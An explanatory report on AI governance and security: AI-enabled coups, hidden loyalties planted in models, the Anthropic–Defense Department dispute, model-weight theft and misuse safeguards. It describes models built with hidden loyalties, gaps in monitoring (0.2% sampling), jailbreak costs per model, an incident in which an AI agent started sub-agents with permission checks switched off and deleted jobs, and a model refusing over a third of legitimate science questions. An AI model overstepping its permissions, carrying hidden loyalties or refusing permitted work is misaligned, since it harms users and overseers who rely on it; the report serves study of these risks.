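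The main objection is that a state can't easily tell when to strike. A nuclear attack is usually unmistakable once it has begun, but a training run for a commercial chatbot may look much like one for a system meant to dominate the world. A state that strikes too early may start a war over an ordinary product, but if it waits too long, the superintelligence may already exist. The saboteurs would have their own always/never problem, because they would always have to stop a bid for dominance and never attack a harmless project.

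To reduce the danger of misunderstandings, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreed warning steps, inspections, and data centres far from cities. They say deterrence could work without lengthy treaty negotiations, but these measures, though helpful, would require a good deal of cooperation between rivals. They also favour covert cyberattacks because training runs often fail for innocent reasons, which would disguise the sabotage. For the same reason, a state might mistake an attack for a bug and miss the warning, or mistake a bug for an attack and retaliate.

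Even a credible threat of sabotage would protect states only from one another. A government could use AI against its own citizens without training anything powerful enough to alarm its rivals.

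## Leaders who use AI to seize power

Even a ruler who turns on his own citizens needs soldiers, clerks and engineers to cooperate. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do the work of these people, allowing a small group, or even one person, to seize power in a country, including an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the executives of frontier developers.

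"AI-Enabled Coups", published in April 2025, considers AI that would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and breaking into computers. It would also control robots able to replace soldiers. According to the paper, the systems that existed then were too limited to help much with a coup, but many researchers and industry leaders found AI this capable plausible within five or ten years.

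### Three routes to power

The most overt way for a leader to seize power with AI is to replace people with AI systems that obey that leader. For example, an army facing a foreign threat might hurriedly buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. The head of state could later order the robots to surround the legislature, and they might comply. This could happen even if nobody who bought the robots wanted a coup. A commander-in-chief has a legitimate claim to his forces' obedience, so people who object to the design may sound unreasonable.

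A leader could also use AI systems with hidden loyalties, which appear to serve their owner while working for someone else. In April 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover, and building a hidden loyalty into a prominent model took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. If AI systems did the research, a chief executive wouldn't need those colleagues. The executive could tell each generation of models to build the loyalty into the next, until the military bought a system that had it.

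The remaining route is exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's. A leader could use it to hack the army's existing robots, or to design and build weapons before anyone noticed. A president might not need weapons if AI could find legal loopholes, tailor propaganda and help him remove the checks on his power one at a time. Forethought expects access to narrow as training costs rise and developers withhold dangerous models from the public. Executives may then exempt themselves from the limits they place on their staff.

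The routes also reinforce one another. An executive whose AI workforce openly obeys him can use it to plant hidden loyalties, and an auditor with weaker AI may be unable to find them.

### Why plotters need other people

Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each independently has a 30% chance of going along with it. All ten will do so about 6 times in a million ($0.3^{10}$). Now suppose the plotter replaces them with robots run by ten copies of one model, which has a 30% chance of accepting his order. If the copies all decide alike, there is only one chance of refusal instead of ten, so his chance of success is 30%.

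Real commanders don't decide independently, because each wants to end up on the winning side. Forethought notes that coups often succeed by creating an impression of inevitable success, and that a few battalions have sometimes been enough. The figure of 6 in a million is therefore much too low. But this dependence also makes a single refusal matter more, since it may convince everyone else that the coup is failing.

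The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because members of the security forces refused to carry it out. Senior officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, resisted from the Russian parliament building. The plotters prepared to storm it, but officers of Alpha, the KGB's elite unit, refused to take part. The defence minister withdrew the troops, and the coup collapsed on its third day. The crowds outside and the plotters' hesitation also mattered. But the plotters had plenty of weapons and couldn't get the people they needed to use them, whereas robots programmed to obey the head of the KGB would probably have attacked.

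Coups are not especially rare. A standard dataset by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne lists 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, or seven to eight a year, and about half of them (227) succeeded. According to Forethought, coups have become less common in recent decades.

These figures are a poor guide to coups that use AI. Powell and Thyne count only attempts by soldiers or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting leader. They leave out a president who shuts down the legislature and a company executive who takes over from outside the state, two of the cases that most worry Forethought. The dataset also omits plots that never became open attempts, many of them presumably because too few officers would join. The 50% success rate therefore covers only plotters who thought they had enough support to try. If AI made supporters unnecessary, more plots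 would go ahead, and there could be many more successful coups even if half the attempts still failed.

Stable democracies rarely experience even an attempted coup. Forethought attributes this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If that is right, the record is weak evidence that a democracy would be safe from coups if its army were made up largely of robots.

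### Winning a battle and running a country

Military superiority doesn't guarantee political control. The United States was far stronger than the Taliban for twenty years, yet the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. A leader who seizes power needs informants, tax collectors and people who turn up for work, and can't get all of these by surrounding the legislature.

Forethought replies that AI could replace these people too, so strikes and civil disobedience would lose their force. But although a few thousand robots might capture a capital, running a country without its people's cooperation would take machines in most of its offices, farms and power stations. There might therefore be a period when a leader could use AI to seize power but not to keep it, though a president who stages a coup starts with a working police force and tax office, which an occupying army usually lacks. Even a failed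 attempt could kill a great many people.

### Safeguards against the people in charge

Most safeguards on today's AI products, such as refusals and monitoring, are aimed at customers. Developers already give some employees models with few safety restrictions. A chief executive could demand one too, and the people who read the monitoring logs are the executive's own employees.

Forethought therefore proposes other measures. The table lists some of the main ones and one way a determined leader might defeat each.

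| Route | Proposed safeguards | How a leader might get round them |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems openly loyal to a leader | Train systems to obey the law; divide command of military robots among several officers | Change the law or declare an emergency |
| Hidden loyalties | Independent audits; separate teams for each stage of development; several military suppliers | Withhold training data from auditors; sell the same underlying model to every supplier |
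| Exclusive access | Disclose new abilities; share access with employees, auditors and legislators | Keep the newest model secret |

Training an AI system to obey the law would give it something like the Alpha officers' ability to refuse orders. But the system might not know enough to recognise an unlawful order, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what is lawful. Inserting a hidden loyalty into an AI system might not be illegal, so Forethought wants a separate rule against it. It also suggests, more tentatively, a ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. This ban would be easier to apply than a general duty to obey the law, but some cases would still be difficult.

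Developers can guard against hidden loyalties by taking a digital fingerprint of a finished model and storing the fingerprint in several places, so that anyone can later check whether someone has altered the model. This won't reveal a loyalty that was already in the model when the fingerprint was taken. To find one, auditors would need the training data and code, along with a record of who changed the code. Forethought also recommends having a team of testers try, under realistic conditions, to obtain an unrestricted model and plant a loyalty in it, to see whether anyone stops them.

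A leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. Forethought answers that many leaders would try only if they had an easy opportunity, and that removing an established safeguard is difficult and may provoke resistance. Trenchard similarly thought that kings became tyrants largely because they had the means. Neither argument applies much to someone who had planned a coup from the beginning.

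### Sharing access without spreading weapons

Sharing access is the most disputed of these proposals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also recommends that many parties, within and across countries, keep access to frontier AI. The obvious objection is that terrorists and hostile states could gain access too. If ten organisations have access to a model that can design viruses, and each has an independent 1% chance of letting it reach a terrorist, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%.

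Forethought accepts a trade-off and would treat each ability differently. It would share strategic advice widely, because a president's opponents need advice as good as his. It would give hacking tools first to those who protect critical systems. It would limit access to weapons design and have several government bodies oversee it.

Whether each party should be able to use a model alone or only with the others' consent depends on what the model is used for. Ten organisations with separate copies of a virus-designing model create ten chances of a leak. If they share one closely guarded copy and several of them must approve each use, they can restrain one another without multiplying that risk. Separate access is better for strategic advice, because a president could use a joint consent rule to block his opponents from getting it, and a leak would usually do less harm.

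Forethought also opposes merging frontier development into a single national project unless other risks make that necessary. A merger could improve security and slow a race between companies, but it would leave nobody outside the project with AI good enough to check its work.

### Anthropic and the US defence department

Forethought recommends that developers use their contracts with governments to rule out dangerous uses. Anthropic's attempt to do so ended up in court in 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies had been using its AI model, Claude, since 2024. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had agreed to terms that allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), those terms had always prohibited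 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers hadn't written existing law with AI surveillance in mind. For example, an agency might lawfully buy many commercial datasets and have AI combine them into a profile of everyone in them. A rule that AI systems must follow the law, like the one Forethought proposes, wouldn't have settled this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whether the law gave enough protection.

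The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and that it didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. These were assurances about $w$, the chance that the holder comes to want to cause harm, and Anthropic wanted a limit that didn't depend on them.

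On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that national security depended on it.

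Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave some six months to make the transition. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

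### Two courts, two answers

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had misused a law meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The department could not impose these penalties, although it was free to choose another supplier.

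Part of the case depended on what Anthropic could do to a model after delivering it. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The department and outside cloud providers also test each new version before use.

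The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against Anthropic under the other law by two to one on 25 September. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the risk depended on what the company did, not why. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

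The majority's fear resembles Forethought's worry about hidden loyalties, since a developer could build something into a model that its buyer would struggle to detect. But Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them for months. A department worried about hidden restrictions could test the models more thoroughly and buy from several developers without blacklisting anyone.

The Defense Department can stop contractors from using Claude in their work for it, but the appeals ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government, ETV Bharat reports. In September the department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek,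 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The two sides still describe the dispute differently. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The California court's account of the negotiations mentions only two limits, on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

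### A check on the state, or another unaccountable power?

Forethought's reasoning suggests that Anthropic was acting as a check. A government can't rewrite a contract on its own, and Forethought wants contracts to let each side veto especially dangerous uses. Anthropic's power over the department was also modest, because refusing to sell a tool gives a company much less power than being able to take it away during a war. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch to one.

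Hegseth answered that "unelected tech executives" were trying to seize a veto over military operations. He had a point about accountability, because voters can't remove Amodei, and Amodei could give up the two limits at any time in return for a better contract. People who rely on his refusal are relying on his character. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. A commander who had to phone a company during an attack would have reason to object. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

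Each side was applying something like the robustness standard to the other. Neither wanted to depend on the other's good intentions, with Anthropic concerned about Americans' privacy and the department about its own operations. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic complained that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

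The government's power seems the more dangerous of the two. If a company refuses to sell, the buyer can go elsewhere, but a government that can blacklist companies for refusing may frighten others into agreeing. This hasn't fully happened. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI published principles for its defence work that exclude mass domestic surveillance and using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI also said that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

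A contract like Anthropic's is also a weak safeguard. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts or the risk scores that the military version of Claude records for them, and the monitoring can't block anything. The ban therefore does little to reduce $s$, the chance that a forbidden use succeeds, unless Claude refuses or someone in the department objects. Congress could write the same limits into law, which would bind every supplier and leave the decision with people voters can remove. Congress would still need inspectors with access to classified systems to check that the department was obeying.

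## Protecting model weights from thieves and insiders

Anthropic could attach conditions to the Defense Department's use of Claude because the department couldn't run the model without Anthropic's agreement. A thief who copied the weights could ignore those conditions.

Someone who stole the model's weights would escape the developer's filters and monitoring, and could cheaply train away the model's refusals. A single theft would therefore defeat nearly every other safeguard.

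RAND (2024), an American research organisation, notes that a thief who has a model's weights would need only its architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), whereas training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million.

Better filters can't make up for weak security. Suppose 1 in 10,000 would-be mass murderers can get the help they want past a developer's filters, but 1 in 100 can get it from a stolen copy of the model. Making the filters ten times better would reduce the total number who get help by less than 1%.

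A developer also can't undo a theft. If the police seize a stolen copy, they may not know how many others exist, and the developer can't fix flaws in any of them. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The harm from a theft shrinks as other developers catch up and defenders prepare, but a thief with a new model can act before defenders are ready.

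### Five levels of attacker

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | What it requires, in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by better hackers | Ordinary good practice, such as updated software and limited access |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Industry best practice throughout; weights kept only on servers; outside security tests |
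| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

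The hardware limit on outgoing data at SL4 is a good example of a robust safeguard. Frontier models take up terabytes of storage. If a model occupies two terabytes and only 50 gigabytes a day can leave the building, stealing a complete copy takes 40 days, whoever the thief is, and the security team has that long to notice. But the limit doesn't protect against someone who can order the team to raise it.

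RAND's security levels summarise expert opinion, and nobody has measured how often each one fails. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible".

In March 2026, a group of engineers and security specialists published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised chips.

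### What the companies say they can stop

In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that the developers' RAND security levels (SLs) weren't public. She estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have begun work on SL4.

Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, a level on its own scale. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's review of the company's latest risk assessment, says these protections cover criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use novel attacks. Anthropic is therefore defending against roughly the attackers in RAND's SL3, minus the most skilled insiders. It says no frontier developer can yet stop the attackers ASL-3 leaves out.

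The other two leading developers have published standards that describe the security they aim for more than the security they have achieved. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommended SL2 for models that could substantially help with biological or cyber attacks, and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required stronger security for more dangerous models but used its own categories instead of RAND's security levels.

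Outsiders can check little about how AI companies protect their model weights. Anthropic's August assessment lists ten controls on its weights, including two-party approval for access and limits on outgoing data. It attaches caveats to six of these controls but redacts the caveats and doesn't identify the six. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The test provides useful evidence about the monitoring but little about whether a thief could reach the weights.

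People can disagree about what a security promise covers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres run Claude. Whether Anthropic has broken its promise depends on whether the promise's exclusions cover people who work for its cloud providers. An assessor would need access to the providers' systems as well as Anthropic's to find out how well the weights are protected in those data centres.

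### Why Anthropic won't promise more by itself

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to it unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the company's reasoning that it might fall behind less careful rivals, which would be bad for safety.

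Improving one developer's security may do little to prevent theft if another's stays weak. If two developers have equally good models, a thief will try the one with weaker security. Suppose he has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from either. If one developer cuts his chance to 5%, he can still go to the other and succeed half the time. This argument is weaker if the developer with better security also has the better model, because then its weights are the ones worth stealing.

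It is also weaker for inexpensive measures. For models that can automate AI research, the same list of industry-wide recommendations includes controls to stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the rules on internal use. Building isolated data centres might cause a developer to lose its lead, but requiring a second approval before the chief executive can use an unrestricted model almost certainly wouldn't, so Anthropic could adopt that rule whatever its competitors did.

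### What is known about theft by states

American officials have mostly accused Chinese companies of distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a large number of answers collected from someone else's. This can produce a good imitation without taking the original weights. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation by foreign entities based mainly in China, according to TechRadar's *'We will be taking action to protect American innovation'*. The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made a similar accusation in September, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026).

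Claims that China has stolen weights are more speculative. After the November 2026 elections, the podcaster Rob Wiblin called it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was stealing them, but he gave no evidence. A lack of known cases isn't very reassuring. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they know of never become public.

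The clearest case of theft so far involves an insider. The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race Runs Through Your Company's Chat Logs* describes how Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account while building AI companies in China. He took documents rather than weights, but he used access Google had given him. He started copying files in 2022, and Google didn't find out until late 2023. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

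### The anthrax letters

Biologists have faced this problem for longer. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent two decades at the US Army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where he worked on anthrax vaccines. He had helped the FBI examine powder from one of the letters. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the case. The Justice Department closed it in February 2010, saying he had acted alone.

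Part of the evidence was genetic. The spores in the letters contained several rare mutations, and investigators traced them to a flask in Ivins's care. More than a hundred people had had access to the flask or samples from it, and the FBI said it had ruled out the others. In February 2011, a National Research Council committee that had reviewed the science at the FBI's request concluded that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source, but that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores had come from. The committee took no position on whether Ivins was guilty.

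Congress tightened the rules with a 2002 law, before anyone had publicly named Ivins. Laboratories holding certain dangerous pathogens had to register, and anyone with access to the pathogens had to pass an FBI background check. That check would probably not have stopped a respected scientist with no criminal record. Rules issued in 2012 also required laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens, including anthrax, to assess each person's suitability before granting access, keep reassessing it, and give staff a way to report worrying behaviour by colleagues.

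Nobody knows how many attacks these rules have prevented. But the case for them doesn't depend on whether Ivins was guilty. If the FBI was right, a trusted insider killed five people. Even if it was wrong, more than a hundred people had access to the institute's flask of anthrax, and investigators couldn't prove which of them, if any, had taken anthrax from it.

### When nothing is missing

AI companies are tightening access to their model weights. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to end standing access to its weights. Employees would need a stated reason and other people's approval to get temporary access, which the company would monitor. The approval requirement resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, and the other controls resemble those in a pathogen laboratory.

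These controls work best when someone can tell that something is gone. In 2007 the Air Force took 36 hours to notice that the six warheads were missing, but it could count them. Anthrax is harder to track, because a thief can take a tiny sample and grow more while the flask looks as full as before. In 2009 Ivins's former institute checked its freezers and found over 9,200 vials that weren't in its records. Weights are harder still, because copying them leaves the original unchanged, so the developer depends heavily on its logs to detect the copying.

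Anthropic's logs of its employees' AI use have gaps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered the incident only because of the deletion. It thinks the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic might not have noticed if the agent had copied files instead.

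Monitoring may cover only a small sample of activity. Anthropic's monitors read 0.2% of one category of internal AI traffic, so someone who made 100 exchanges in that category would have about an 18% chance of having even one of them read.

Contractors are another weak point. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a few people at its data-labelling vendors had used its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, outside their assigned work. Anthropic found out only because an outsider told it, after several weeks, and it then closed the route quickly. The contractors didn't get any weights.

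### Slower research and watched employees

RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that a developer couldn't protect its weights without limiting access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The draft SL5 standard may even make it infeasible to train one model across distant data centres, because it would require large data transfers between them to use physical storage devices.

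If stricter security slowed research by 10%, a developer would be about five weeks behind where it could have been after a year, which is a lot for a company with a three-month lead. But if a rival steals the weights, the developer loses its whole lead at once. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to adopt some security, though not as much as the public needs, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others.

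Under the draft standard, people with the most sensitive access would face in-depth interviews, intensive monitoring of their work and restrictions after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether, even with these measures, private companies can vet people well enough without government help.

Monitoring will also produce false accusations, because thieves are rare. In a company with 5,000 employees, one of them a thief, a system that catches 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of honest people would flag about 50 innocent employees and might still miss the thief. A flag can justify a closer look at someone's access, but not much more. The anthrax investigators spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, before clearing him in 2008, the same year the government agreed to settle with him for about $5.8 million. Limits on outgoing data avoid this problem because they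 don't single anyone out.

### Secrecy and whistleblowers

Developers need to keep some security details secret, because publishing every weakness in their defences would help thieves. But a company can also use security as an excuse to hide broken promises. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it wouldn't enforce the agreements.

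Whistleblower protection lets employees report misconduct without publishing the secrets that security depends on. An engineer who learns that her company has stopped enforcing two-party approval could tell a regulator, who could investigate without publicly revealing how the approval system works. The law would forbid the company from punishing her. Ordinary whistleblower laws often cover only reports of illegal conduct, so they may not protect an employee who reports that her company has broken a voluntary safety promise.

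California's AI safety law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also protects employees from retaliation for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A contractor who happens to find a problem may not be protected. In November, Wiblin saw signs that large majorities in Congress might support a federal law protecting AI staff who report dangers.

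Companies can set up their own reporting channels too. Anthropic introduced a revised policy against retaliation in February 2026 and published it in March. The policy gives employees more ways to report breaches of the company's safety rules and lets them ask informally whether something might be a breach. This should help with a careless manager, but it is less useful against a chief executive if everyone who receives the reports works for her.

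Protected reporting also strengthens two-party approval, because employees are more willing to report a colleague's improper request if it won't cost them their jobs.

Some security measures make whistleblowing harder. If each employee sees only a small part of the company's work, fewer people will know enough to recognise misconduct. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for "concerning behavior by insiders". This might catch a thief, but it could also let an executive find out who opened a document that later reached a regulator. Anyone who can search the logs should therefore need approval from someone the executive can't dismiss, and employees should be able to contact the regulator without using the company's computers.

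## Company safeguards against biological and cyber attacks

If a developer keeps its model weights secure, most people who want to misuse the model have to send their requests to the developer's own computers, which gives the developer several chances to stop them. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by Isabella Duan and colleagues, divides current practice into five measures. Developers filter the model's training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use, and limit who gets access. They also evaluate each model before release, which helps them decide how strict the other measures need to be.

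### One request and five safeguards

Suppose a man with a biology degree asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily.

A model may lack dangerous knowledge because its developer removed documents on the subject before training it. Researchers at EleutherAI, Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute tested this approach. O'Brien, one of the researchers, reports in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that simple filtering seems to keep unsafe knowledge out of a model, though with limitations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that people can get round such measures by putting the knowledge back, either in the conversation or through further training.

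If the model does know how to help with such an attack, its training should make it refuse. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* calls this protection fragile because it only suppresses the knowledge. Refusal training can work only if people must use the model through an interface the developer monitors.

In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to monitor chatbot conversations in several stages. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, would score a user's question and then the answer as the chatbot writes it, so the system could stop the answer partway through. Afterwards, a cheap model would scan the conversation and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. If staff discovered a new way past the classifiers, they would retrain them and could change the chatbot's instructions in the meantime.

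Anthropic applies its strictest filters to users it doesn't know. A vaccine laboratory could apply for looser ones, and Anthropic would check how trustworthy the laboratory was and whether its work was beneficial. Such exemptions are necessary, but they give people outside the company privileged access that they could misuse. Bruce Ivins, the Army biodefense researcher whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, would probably have qualified for an exemption.

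Evaluation before release should show how well these safeguards work. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer that pays testers to attack its safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to evade them. The developer then uses that estimate in a model of how much the AI would help attackers. The model produces an estimate of the remaining risk, and its accuracy depends on how good the testers are.

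The chatbot's own refusals and the classifiers can fail together, because an attacker who disguises his purpose well may get past both. Filtering the training data avoids this weakness, since the model can't reveal what it never learned, however the request is worded.

Strict filters also block a lot of harmless work. The testing company Vals AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions, and an older model answered any that Fable 5 refused. Together they scored 93%, but the score fell to 56% when Vals counted refusals as failures, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Fable 5 must therefore have refused more than a third of the questions. Vals's overall index barely changed, so the refusals mostly affected scientists.

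### What it costs to get past the safeguards

Testers have repeatedly found ways past these safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, shows that the effort required varies enormously between developers. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models to look for "universal jailbreaks", reusable methods that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. It then calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one.

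Finding a jailbreak that worked in every field tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. The cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one the same way would cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI says these figures are optimistic because they assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of successful methods tenfold. And $14,000 is not much money for a terrorist group. But the figures leave out the chance of getting caught, and a developer has many chances to notice someone who sends thousands of suspicious prompts.

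Anthropic has since built an automated system to attack its own biological weapons classifiers. It compared the system with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks. The goal was to match or exceed what all the participants found together in the bounties run between April and September 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, though this is Anthropic's assessment of its own work.

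Real attempts at misuse also provide evidence about how well safeguards work. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes several cases in which researchers tried to use its models for biological work that could have harmful uses. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* calls it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted all of them. But a company can report only the attempts it notices, so the report can't show what share of all attempts Anthropic catches.

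### Do chatbots help novices?

These safeguards matter only if the models would otherwise help people do harm, and in written tests they do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a study published in March 2026 in which novices with access to several AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only internet search. In a larger study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), 527 non-experts wrote attack plans and 67 specialists judged them. The developer then changed the model's training and content filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the danger thresholds the researchers had set beforehand.

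Laboratory work takes practical skill as well as knowledge. In a randomised trial that Anthropic supported, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the rest could use only the internet. The main measure was completing all the core tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did.

That is 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, which is too few to support firm conclusions. By the usual 95% standard, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI nearly tripling it. The AI group also did somewhat better on some individual tasks. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but it provides little evidence about smaller effects and even less about later models. Anthropic's *Responsible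 Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's explanation of its rewritten safety policy, calls the results ambiguous and points out that developers release stronger models before such studies finish.

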